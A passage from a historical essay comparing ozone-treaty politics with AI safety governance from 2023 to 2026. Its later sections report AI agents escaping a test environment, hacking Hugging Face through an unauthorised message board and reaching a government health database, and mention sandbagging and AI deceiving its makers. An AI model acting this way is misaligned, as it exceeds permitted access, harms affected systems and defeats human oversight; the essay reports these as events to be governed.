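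Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine from CFCs. Andersen and colleagues write that this went beyond the evidence, because nobody had yet proved the cause. Two other possible explanations were that changing winds were lifting air with little ozone from lower down, and that nitrogen compounds formed when the Sun is especially active were destroying ozone. The standard chlorine cycle could not explain the hole, because its second step needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica in early spring.

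In 1986 the American chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues suggested that clouds explained the ozone loss over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, and the air gets so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react and release chlorine gas, which the spring sunlight splits into single atoms. These react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide, as before. But the chlorine monoxide molecules then pair up, and sunlight breaks the pairs apart and frees their chlorine, so the cycle can continue without single oxygen atoms.

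Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that spring and found unusually large amounts of active chlorine. The strongest evidence came from a NASA aircraft that flew from Chile into the hole in August and September 1987. On 16 September its instruments recorded ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the same day. The scientists announced their first results two weeks later. In March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole.

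Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The negotiators had agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions because no model could account for it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that it had not influenced the treaty. That is hard to accept in full, because the hole was a trigger event and the delegates had still seen the maps in the newspapers. Benedick also had a reason to play it down, since the treaty looks like a greater diplomatic achievement if fear did not drive governments to sign it.

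### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

In November 1986 the State Department set out the American position that countries should freeze their use of CFCs and then cut it in stages, by as much as 95 per cent, with regular reviews of the science. The EPA supported this position. Formal negotiations began in Geneva that December.

Other parts of the administration objected in the spring of 1987, when it became clear that a strong treaty was possible. The best-known objector was Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, and officials at the Commerce Department, the budget office and the White House science office had similar doubts. They argued that the science was uncertain, that the cuts would be expensive, and that the United States might bear the cost while other countries stayed out. They took the matter to the Domestic Policy Council, a group of cabinet members, hoping to weaken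 the position Benedick was already defending abroad.

At the end of May, newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested "personal protection" as an alternative, meaning hats, sunglasses and sun cream. Hodel said the reports misrepresented him, but the leak made his side of the argument embarrassing to defend in public. Critics pointed out that fish and crops could not wear hats or sunglasses, and environmentalists wore both to a press conference.

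His side also lost the economic argument. The president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth much more than the controls were expected to cost, even allowing for the uncertainties. Opponents of regulation had demanded cost-benefit analysis for years, and they could not easily dismiss one by Reagan's own economists. The economists relied on atmospheric scientists to estimate how much ozone the controls would save.

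Congress also pressed for a strong treaty. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution supporting one. Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus had introduced bills to cut American use of CFCs whatever other countries did, and to restrict imports from countries that did not follow. At a hearing in May, Chafee asked Benedick whether the bills helped him in the negotiations, and Benedick said they did.

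Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA that month on nearly every point. The support of his secretary of state, George Shultz, and of the economists is enough to explain the decision. There is no good evidence for the frequent suggestion that he was influenced by having had skin cancers removed from his nose.

The scientists supplied evidence to two agencies that already wanted a treaty, and those agencies defeated the ones that opposed it with help from the Senate, a lawsuit and a leak. The scientists did not persuade the officials who opposed them. If Gorsuch had still been running the EPA, the same evidence would have had far less support inside the government.

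### European reluctance

European companies exported about a third of the CFCs they made, and they had gained customers abroad after the American aerosol ban. In 1980 the European Community had agreed not to expand its production capacity and to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent. The factories were running well below capacity, so they could still increase production substantially. European manufacturers insisted that they had no good alternatives to CFCs in sprays, but Andersen and colleagues note that European aerosols sold in the United States were already free of CFCs.

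Britain and France were the most reluctant, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, remained sceptical of the science even after the treaty. Some European officials suspected that DuPont had substitutes ready and that the Americans were using concern about the ozone layer to capture the market. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted larger cuts.

The Community's negotiating procedure helped supporters of stricter controls. A committee of the past, present and next holders of the rotating presidency drew up the Community's positions. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the committee could support stricter controls once Britain had left it, although Britain could still block a decision by all twelve governments. Scientists also helped when modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, in April 1987 to compare what their models predicted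 under different policies. Their results were similar enough to weaken the claim that forecasts of ozone loss were peculiar to American scientists.

The British government changed its mind after the treaty. It had appointed a group of British scientists to review the evidence, and they reported in 1987 and again in 1988. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, had trained as a chemist, and by late 1988 she was calling for faster action. In March 1989 the Community's members agreed to phase out CFCs by the end of the century. By then ICI was also developing substitutes, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from the company's new plans.

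### What the governments agreed in Montreal

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are fire-extinguishing gases whose bromine also destroys ozone. The first cuts were fairly small, but governments soon made them much stricter.

| Agreement | CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989; cut by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998 | Halons frozen from 1992 |
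| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Halons and carbon tetrachloride phased out by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Halons phased out by 1994; first limits on methyl bromide and on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a weaker class of ozone-destroying gases used as substitutes |

These dates applied to industrial countries. The limits covered both production and consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. A limit on production alone would have suited the European exporters, since countries that imported CFCs would have had nowhere else to buy them. The treaty also weighted each gas by how much ozone it destroys, so a government could cut whichever gases were cheapest to replace, as long as the weighted total came down.

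Members agreed to stop buying the gases from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling the gases to them. They would also restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to make money from CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers. Andersen and colleagues give these measures much of the credit for the treaty's early success. They also point out that multinational companies based in member countries owned many of the factories that used the gases in poorer countries.

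The treaty required members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards. If the evidence had changed, they could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which would bind every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical took a formal amendment, which each country had to ratify. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the United Nations Environment Programme, set up four panels to advise on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. He let them publish without political censorship and invited industry engineers onto the technology panel, particularly from companies that had promised to give up the gases.

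The reviews mattered more than the original cuts, because under the 1987 terms chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into the twenty-first century. Reluctant governments could more easily sign a treaty that required only half of what might be necessary, and the reviews then gave scientists a regular chance to ask for the rest.

Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the gases per person each year had ten more years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 governments therefore created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching. The administration of George H. W. Bush opposed new money for it that spring, but gave in a few weeks later after protests from allies, members of Congress and American companies. China and India then joined. In November 2026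 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff.

Governments report their own figures on ozone-depleting chemicals and no inspectors visit the factories, but scientists can check the reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

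### How DuPont changed its position

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In testimony to Congress and newspaper advertisements in 1974 and 1975, it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It opposed regulation in the meantime but also began looking for substitutes. The most promising were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but cost several times as much to make. The company ended most of this work after Reagan's election made regulation unlikely. Forecasts of ozone loss were also falling at the time, which made substitutes seem less necessary.

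In September 1986 the industry's Alliance said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon went further and supported a limit on worldwide emissions. The company restarted its research and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. By then scientists had reported the ozone hole but had not explained it, and the joint assessment had found CFCs building up quickly. The EPA was also under a court deadline, which gave DuPont a commercial reason to prefer rules that also applied to its foreign competitors.

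DuPont's last change of position took less than three weeks. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators who had reminded him of the company's old promise that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole, and that ozone over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by about 2 or 3 per cent since 1969. Mack McFarland, DuPont's chief science adviser on CFCs, took the findings to senior managers. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

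This sequence comes about as close as anything in the ozone case to showing that evidence changed a company's decision. When Heckert refused on 4 March, the treaty and the research on substitutes already existed, so the only obvious change afterwards was the new findings. They probably had such a quick effect because the treaty had already limited the future of CFCs, and because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. Giving them up would have been much harder in 1975, or for a company that sold little else.

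### Three explanations of the treaty

Haas credits the epistemic community, the network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. His *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* describes their methods as ranging from "the persuasion of individuals to the capture of various decision-making channels". The American case fits this description well. Watson was at NASA, Benedick was at the State Department, and the EPA had committed officials, so people who accepted the scientists' account of the problem wrote much of the American position. Britain also had good atmospheric scientists, but they had less influence on policy until 1988, and the British government acted later.

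The members of the network shared values as well as an understanding of the chemistry. In 1988 a scientist who worked with an environmental group told Haas that their opponents were "Martians", with different values. If people disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, better measurements alone would not have led them to agree.

The political scientist Karen Litfin put more weight on that point in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that scientific knowledge did not determine policy by itself, because the facts available in 1987 were consistent with several policies, and that the outcome depended on how people framed those facts. She emphasised the role of "knowledge brokers", often officials without much standing as researchers, who selected and translated the science for decision makers.

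One of her examples is the idea of chlorine loading. The debate had been about how much ozone would disappear, which depended on complicated models. EPA analysts asked instead how far emissions would have to fall to stop chlorine building up in the air. CFCs break down so slowly that the atmosphere was losing only about 15 tons for every 100 that people released, so keeping the amount steady would take a cut of about 85 per cent. The calculation was easy to follow, and it made a freeze look inadequate without any forecast of ozone loss.

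Litfin also thought that the hole affected the negotiations, even though it was not on the agenda, because it made people more willing to act before they had proof. This explains the treaty's timing better than Haas's account does. In September 1987 scientists had not agreed on the cause of the hole, and their forecasts of global loss were no worse than in the late 1970s, so the main change was that waiting for certainty now looked dangerous.

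Economists look instead at what countries and companies had to gain. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that by the end of the 1980s many countries had cut their emissions by much more than the treaty required, which suggests that they would largely have made these cuts anyway. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argued that DuPont supported regulation because it expected to replace a cheap product that many competitors also sold with expensive substitutes. In Scott Barrett's theory of treaties, the trade measures matter most, because they made it costly to stay out.

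Interests explain a good deal about who resisted, but less about why the United States government decided that cutting CFCs was in its interest, because that calculation depended on a danger nobody could have known about without the scientists. The scientists may also have convinced the countries that cut early. If DuPont had been planning to profit from a ban, it would hardly have dropped its research around 1981 or refused to stop production in early March 1988. The market for substitutes also turned out to be smaller than the theory implies. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the former uses had switched to HFCs and similar chemicals. In most other cases, users adopted different technologies or did without.

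Once regulation seemed likely, DuPont had less reason to fight it, because it had the laboratories to develop HFCs and could expect to do better than smaller producers. The scientists therefore had the most leverage over the company after 1986, when they were no longer asking it to give up a market with nothing to replace it.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals listed in the treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone hole still forms every year, and its size depends partly on the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the smallest since the early 1990s. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA quotes an estimate that that year's hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of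 these chemicals as it did at the peak around 2000.

Some scientists think recovery is slower than it should be. Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Kovac, in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing, but extreme weather* (2026), that the hole had mostly shown no major improvement in recent years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research showing that recovery could be delayed by up to a decade. Causes include debris from spacecraft and leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories still use to make other products.

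In their last full assessment, published in 2022, the treaty's scientists projected that if governments keep to their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. They will release their next one at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

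## 2023 to spring 2026: AI safety advocates lose government partners and turn to international forums

AI researchers followed the precedent of the recombinant DNA conference before they faced a hostile government. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, brought researchers from universities and companies to Asilomar. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. These included strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves, and cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety.

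In 1975 the biologists had agreed on four levels of containment, and a funding agency was ready to enforce them. The AI principles specified no precautions, and the companies that would have had to follow them did not depend on a public agency for funding.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though these executives did not promise to stop developing AI. DuPont's chairman had not signed Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about CFCs, which his company made.

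On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, limited to 100 people from 30 countries. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, counts 29 signatories to the summit's declaration. Both governments also set up AI safety institutes to test new models. For a little over a year, advocates had partners inside the British and American governments, as the ozone scientists had at the EPA in the mid-1980s.

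### The turn in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI. He explained his AI policy three days later in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made "global AI dominance" the goal and directed officials to suspend or rescind any measures under Biden's order that stood in the way.

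The next summit was in Paris that February. According to the Spectator's transcript, Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, which 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, supported. Their refusal is weaker evidence of hostility than it looks, because the French hosts had already shifted the focus from safety to investment, and signatories were asked to do almost nothing about catastrophic risk. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while a British spokesperson complained that it did not address harder questions about national security. The Future of Life Institute also urged countries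 not to sign because it found the text too vague. Vance's speech is better evidence of the US administration's views.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit, but scientists worried about catastrophe still had a partner in the British government. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would add a team on criminal misuse and continue to study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Ten days later, a minister cited scientists' warnings that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, according to the parliamentary record at Parallel Parliament (2025).

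The American institute changed more, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but it would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. He was right about the testing, but the agency now had instructions to resist foreign rules, whereas American officials had led the push for an ozone treaty in 1987.

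The administration stated its position most clearly at the India summit in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, dated the change in American policy to Vance's speech and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States nevertheless signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China and dozens of other countries. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the signature noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. It adds that Kratsios also described regulatory frameworks as a necessity and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one. But signing the declaration committed the United States to little, since Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in it.

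This hostility combines attitudes that earlier scientists mostly met separately. Like the opponents of the ozone treaty in Reagan's cabinet, the administration dislikes regulating industry. It also distrusts international bodies because rivals might use them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, it complained that too many international efforts favoured burdensome rules or "have been influenced by Chinese companies". Even so, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to continue talks on AI safety, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

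### A Pugwash for AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the closest copy of Pugwash, began before the turn in American policy, in October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from companies developing AI, supports the meetings. Each meeting lasts a few days at most and produces a statement that the participants sign.

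| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | International coordination to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for AI safety authorities; proof of safety from developers; much more money for research on safety and verification |
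| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The founders feared a danger comparable to the one Pugwash addressed. Their first statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, warned that AI systems might escape human control altogether. In Beijing they wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Nathan Gardels compares the dialogues with Pugwash in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He credits the Pugwash conferences with nearly the same treaties that Mikhail Millionshchikov listed for his superiors in 1972, but historians can support only part of that list. Gardels also had a reason to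 be enthusiastic, since he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.

The dialogues do resemble Pugwash in bringing together well-connected people from rival countries as individuals. The Chinese participants include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also privately discussed AI safety with Chinese officials around the time of the Shanghai meeting.

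The organisers describe no such meetings with American officials. Some of the American participants had once held government posts, but none had a position comparable to Jerome Wiesner's under Kennedy. In the 1960s the American scientists at Pugwash needed to persuade the Soviet government, and their Soviet colleagues could reach its leaders. Now the American government rejects international control, while participants in the dialogues have their best access to the Chinese government. They may help China's leaders understand the danger, but they have no evident route to the officials who set American policy.

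The participants also differ from Pugwash's in whom they work for. The signatories in Beijing included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice. Their participation gives the dialogues a route to the companies that build the technology, which matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, but it weakens Gardels's argument that only the moral authority of "disinterested scientists" can balance the money and national rivalry behind AI.

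The London statement's requests were closer to what hostile officials already accept. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some state-level abilities to carry out cyberattacks. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models, the most capable ones. The American government's testing centre also works on the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a state can fear criminals who use AI without accepting a limit on its own AI programme. The London statement mentioned the loss of human control, the main subject in Shanghai a year earlier, as one of the challenges ahead.

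### Two public appeals

More than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, released in September 2025 as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Red lines are international prohibitions on particular AI capabilities, behaviours or uses. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the companies' chief executives. They asked governments to have red lines in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

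Like the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the call relied on famous names from many countries, but it also had signatures from senior Chinese scientists, which the manifesto lacked. Russell and his colleagues asked governments only to renounce war as a means of settling disputes, while the red lines campaign wanted an enforceable agreement within about 15 months, without specifying what it should prohibit. Transformer notes that many of the same people had already signed a more specific list, which included autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging", when a model hides its abilities during a test. Leaving the list out probably made the call easier to sign, but governments would have had to settle the hardest questions themselves.

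Deadlines had also helped the ozone campaign. Governments had agreed to a target date for the Montreal talks, and a court had set a deadline for the EPA, but the red lines deadline was not binding on anyone. When governments met in New Delhi five months later, the declaration they signed contained no prohibitions. Transformer had said the call was unlikely to change policy, largely because of American opposition.

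In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a blunter appeal. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

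Like Bertrand Russell in 1955, the institute sought signatories from opposing political camps. Bannon's name made it harder for the administration to treat the appeal as the work of its opponents. But he was a former adviser who held no office, so the administration could ignore him as easily as it could ignore a scientist.

The appeal is closer to the Berg letter of 1974 in that it asks for work to stop. But the biologists named experiments that any laboratory could recognise, gave up some of their own work and expected to meet within months to decide what came next. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and experts do not agree on which research would produce it, so a company could support the prohibition without changing its work. The appeal also did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

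### Assessments without a treaty

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the evidence. Bengio led the first International AI Safety Report, which came out a week before the Paris summit, where leaders talked mostly about investment. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the British institute still provided some of the staff. An advisory panel commented on drafts, with one member each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD group of mostly rich countries. China nominated a member but the United States did not. Many American academics still took part, and American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reviewed the text.

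The obvious precedent is the ozone assessment that Robert Watson organised in 1986. Like the AI report, it involved well over 100 scientists and made no policy recommendations. However, diplomats could not dispute the ozone assessment without contradicting scientists from their own countries. An American official can more easily dismiss the AI report as a foreign document, because the British government published it and the US government did not nominate anyone to its panel.

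Watson's assessment also had ready users at the EPA and the State Department, where officials wanted a treaty that governments had already agreed to negotiate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm, and they leave the choice to governments. Molina and Rowland faced a similar dilemma in 1974, but they called for a ban on CFC aerosols.

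Bengio argues for restraint elsewhere, including in the two public appeals. Keeping his opinions out of the report probably makes it acceptable to more governments, but members of the ozone network also worked inside the agencies that wrote policy. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he says efforts to reduce the risks are lagging and "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and report each year without prescribing policy. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

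The UN's AI panel resembles the panels that Mostafa Tolba set up in 1988 to advise members of the Montreal Protocol. Those panels reported to governments that had already accepted limits on CFCs, whereas the AI panel reports to a meeting that has set no limits on AI. In that respect, the UN's work on AI is closer to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which also contained no controls. The convention led to the Montreal Protocol within three years, but by then the American government was pressing for a treaty.

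The first Global Dialogue took place in the summer of 2026, after organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Besides American opposition, advocates faced a difference in priorities. Most of the groups that sent submissions ranked safety first, but governments gave priority to "capacity-building", or help in developing and using AI. China and India had likewise refused to join the ozone treaty until richer countries agreed to pay the extra cost. Advocates who go to the UN because Washington has turned them down will find that many governments there care most about getting more AI.

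## Summer to December 2026: AI incidents, new appeals and the response of governments

In July 2026 Pugwash helped organise an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. More than 200 people, including nuclear weapons experts, religious leaders and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. Pugwash's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, told them that the parallels with the dawn of the nuclear age were stark, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*.

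On 16 July, over a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration (Diaz-Maurin, *AI for peace*, 2026). It addressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The signatories wanted to prevent this process from becoming fully automatic unless people could monitor and halt the systems (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). They also asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command and launch of nuclear weapons, so that people would keep meaningful control.

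These requests are more specific than anything in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, but each has a large loophole. A company with a working off switch could automate all its research and still comply, and any government could describe its own use of AI as careful. The participants knew about part of the problem, since Pugwash reports that they kept returning to what counts as meaningful human control. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point and said its value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

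### The break-in at Hugging Face and the employees' letter

That month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI later described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

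The Rome assembly was not a response to the break-in, since a conference of that size takes months to arrange and laureates meeting in Chicago a year earlier had already called for talks between states on AI. The companies' interest in regulation also seems to predate the break-in. By 17 July the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI, as Constantin notes in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body, but not on how much the US government should do.

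At the end of July, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow such research, a request Clarke calls vague.

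Unlike the biologists who signed the Berg letter, the AI developers did not promise to stop any of their own work. They had reason not to, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. But their letter left the first step to a government that had already rejected international control.

### The company heads and the White House

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that safety work needed time to keep up, and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. All four statements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

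Amodei's title echoes the employees' letter from six weeks earlier. The letter may have influenced him, or he may have borrowed a phrase that people in the industry were already using.

The White House was unmoved. Trump called the threat to human existence a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. In the same post he singled out Amodei and reminded AI companies of the government's criminal and regulatory power over them. Anthropic had reason to take this seriously, because the Pentagon had earlier labelled it a supply-chain risk and the administration had held up the release of its Mythos model (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

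David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, replied that the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He was right that no law stopped them, but each company wanted its competitors to face the same limits, as DuPont had with CFCs.

### A week at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's annual week of speeches began nine days after Amodei's essay. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the order of events. On Monday 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Most were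 European, and neither the United States nor China joined.

On Tuesday Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he described AI's critics as the same people who had warned of death from global warming. Many of them are not the same people, and the critics that month included the heads of the largest American AI companies. But anyone who accepts the comparison can dismiss a new warning without looking at the evidence, because it comes from people they already distrust. Trump added that "we have to be careful" but proposed no limits.

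France had arranged for the Security Council to discuss the most advanced AI models on Wednesday. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The companies asked for more international cooperation than their government wanted, the reverse of the ozone talks in 1987.

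Australia's prime minister disclosed another incident that day. An OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

### Two agreements in four days

Late on Friday 25 September, after a three-day summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement used Trump's new name for the technology, "super intelligence", and said the dialogue would next meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI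 safety channel* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been working on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Trump's speech on Tuesday. The administration was therefore rejecting global rules and negotiating with China at the same time.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the heads of several technology companies, including Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and have a board committee at each company review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, turning the steps into law over time "may make sense". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree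 to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying that the companies would be policing each other.

No public agency can penalise a company that ignores the accord, a weakness it shares with the AI principles agreed at Asilomar in 2017. It is more useful than those principles in one respect, because an auditor can check whether a company has the controls it promised.

### Shenzhen

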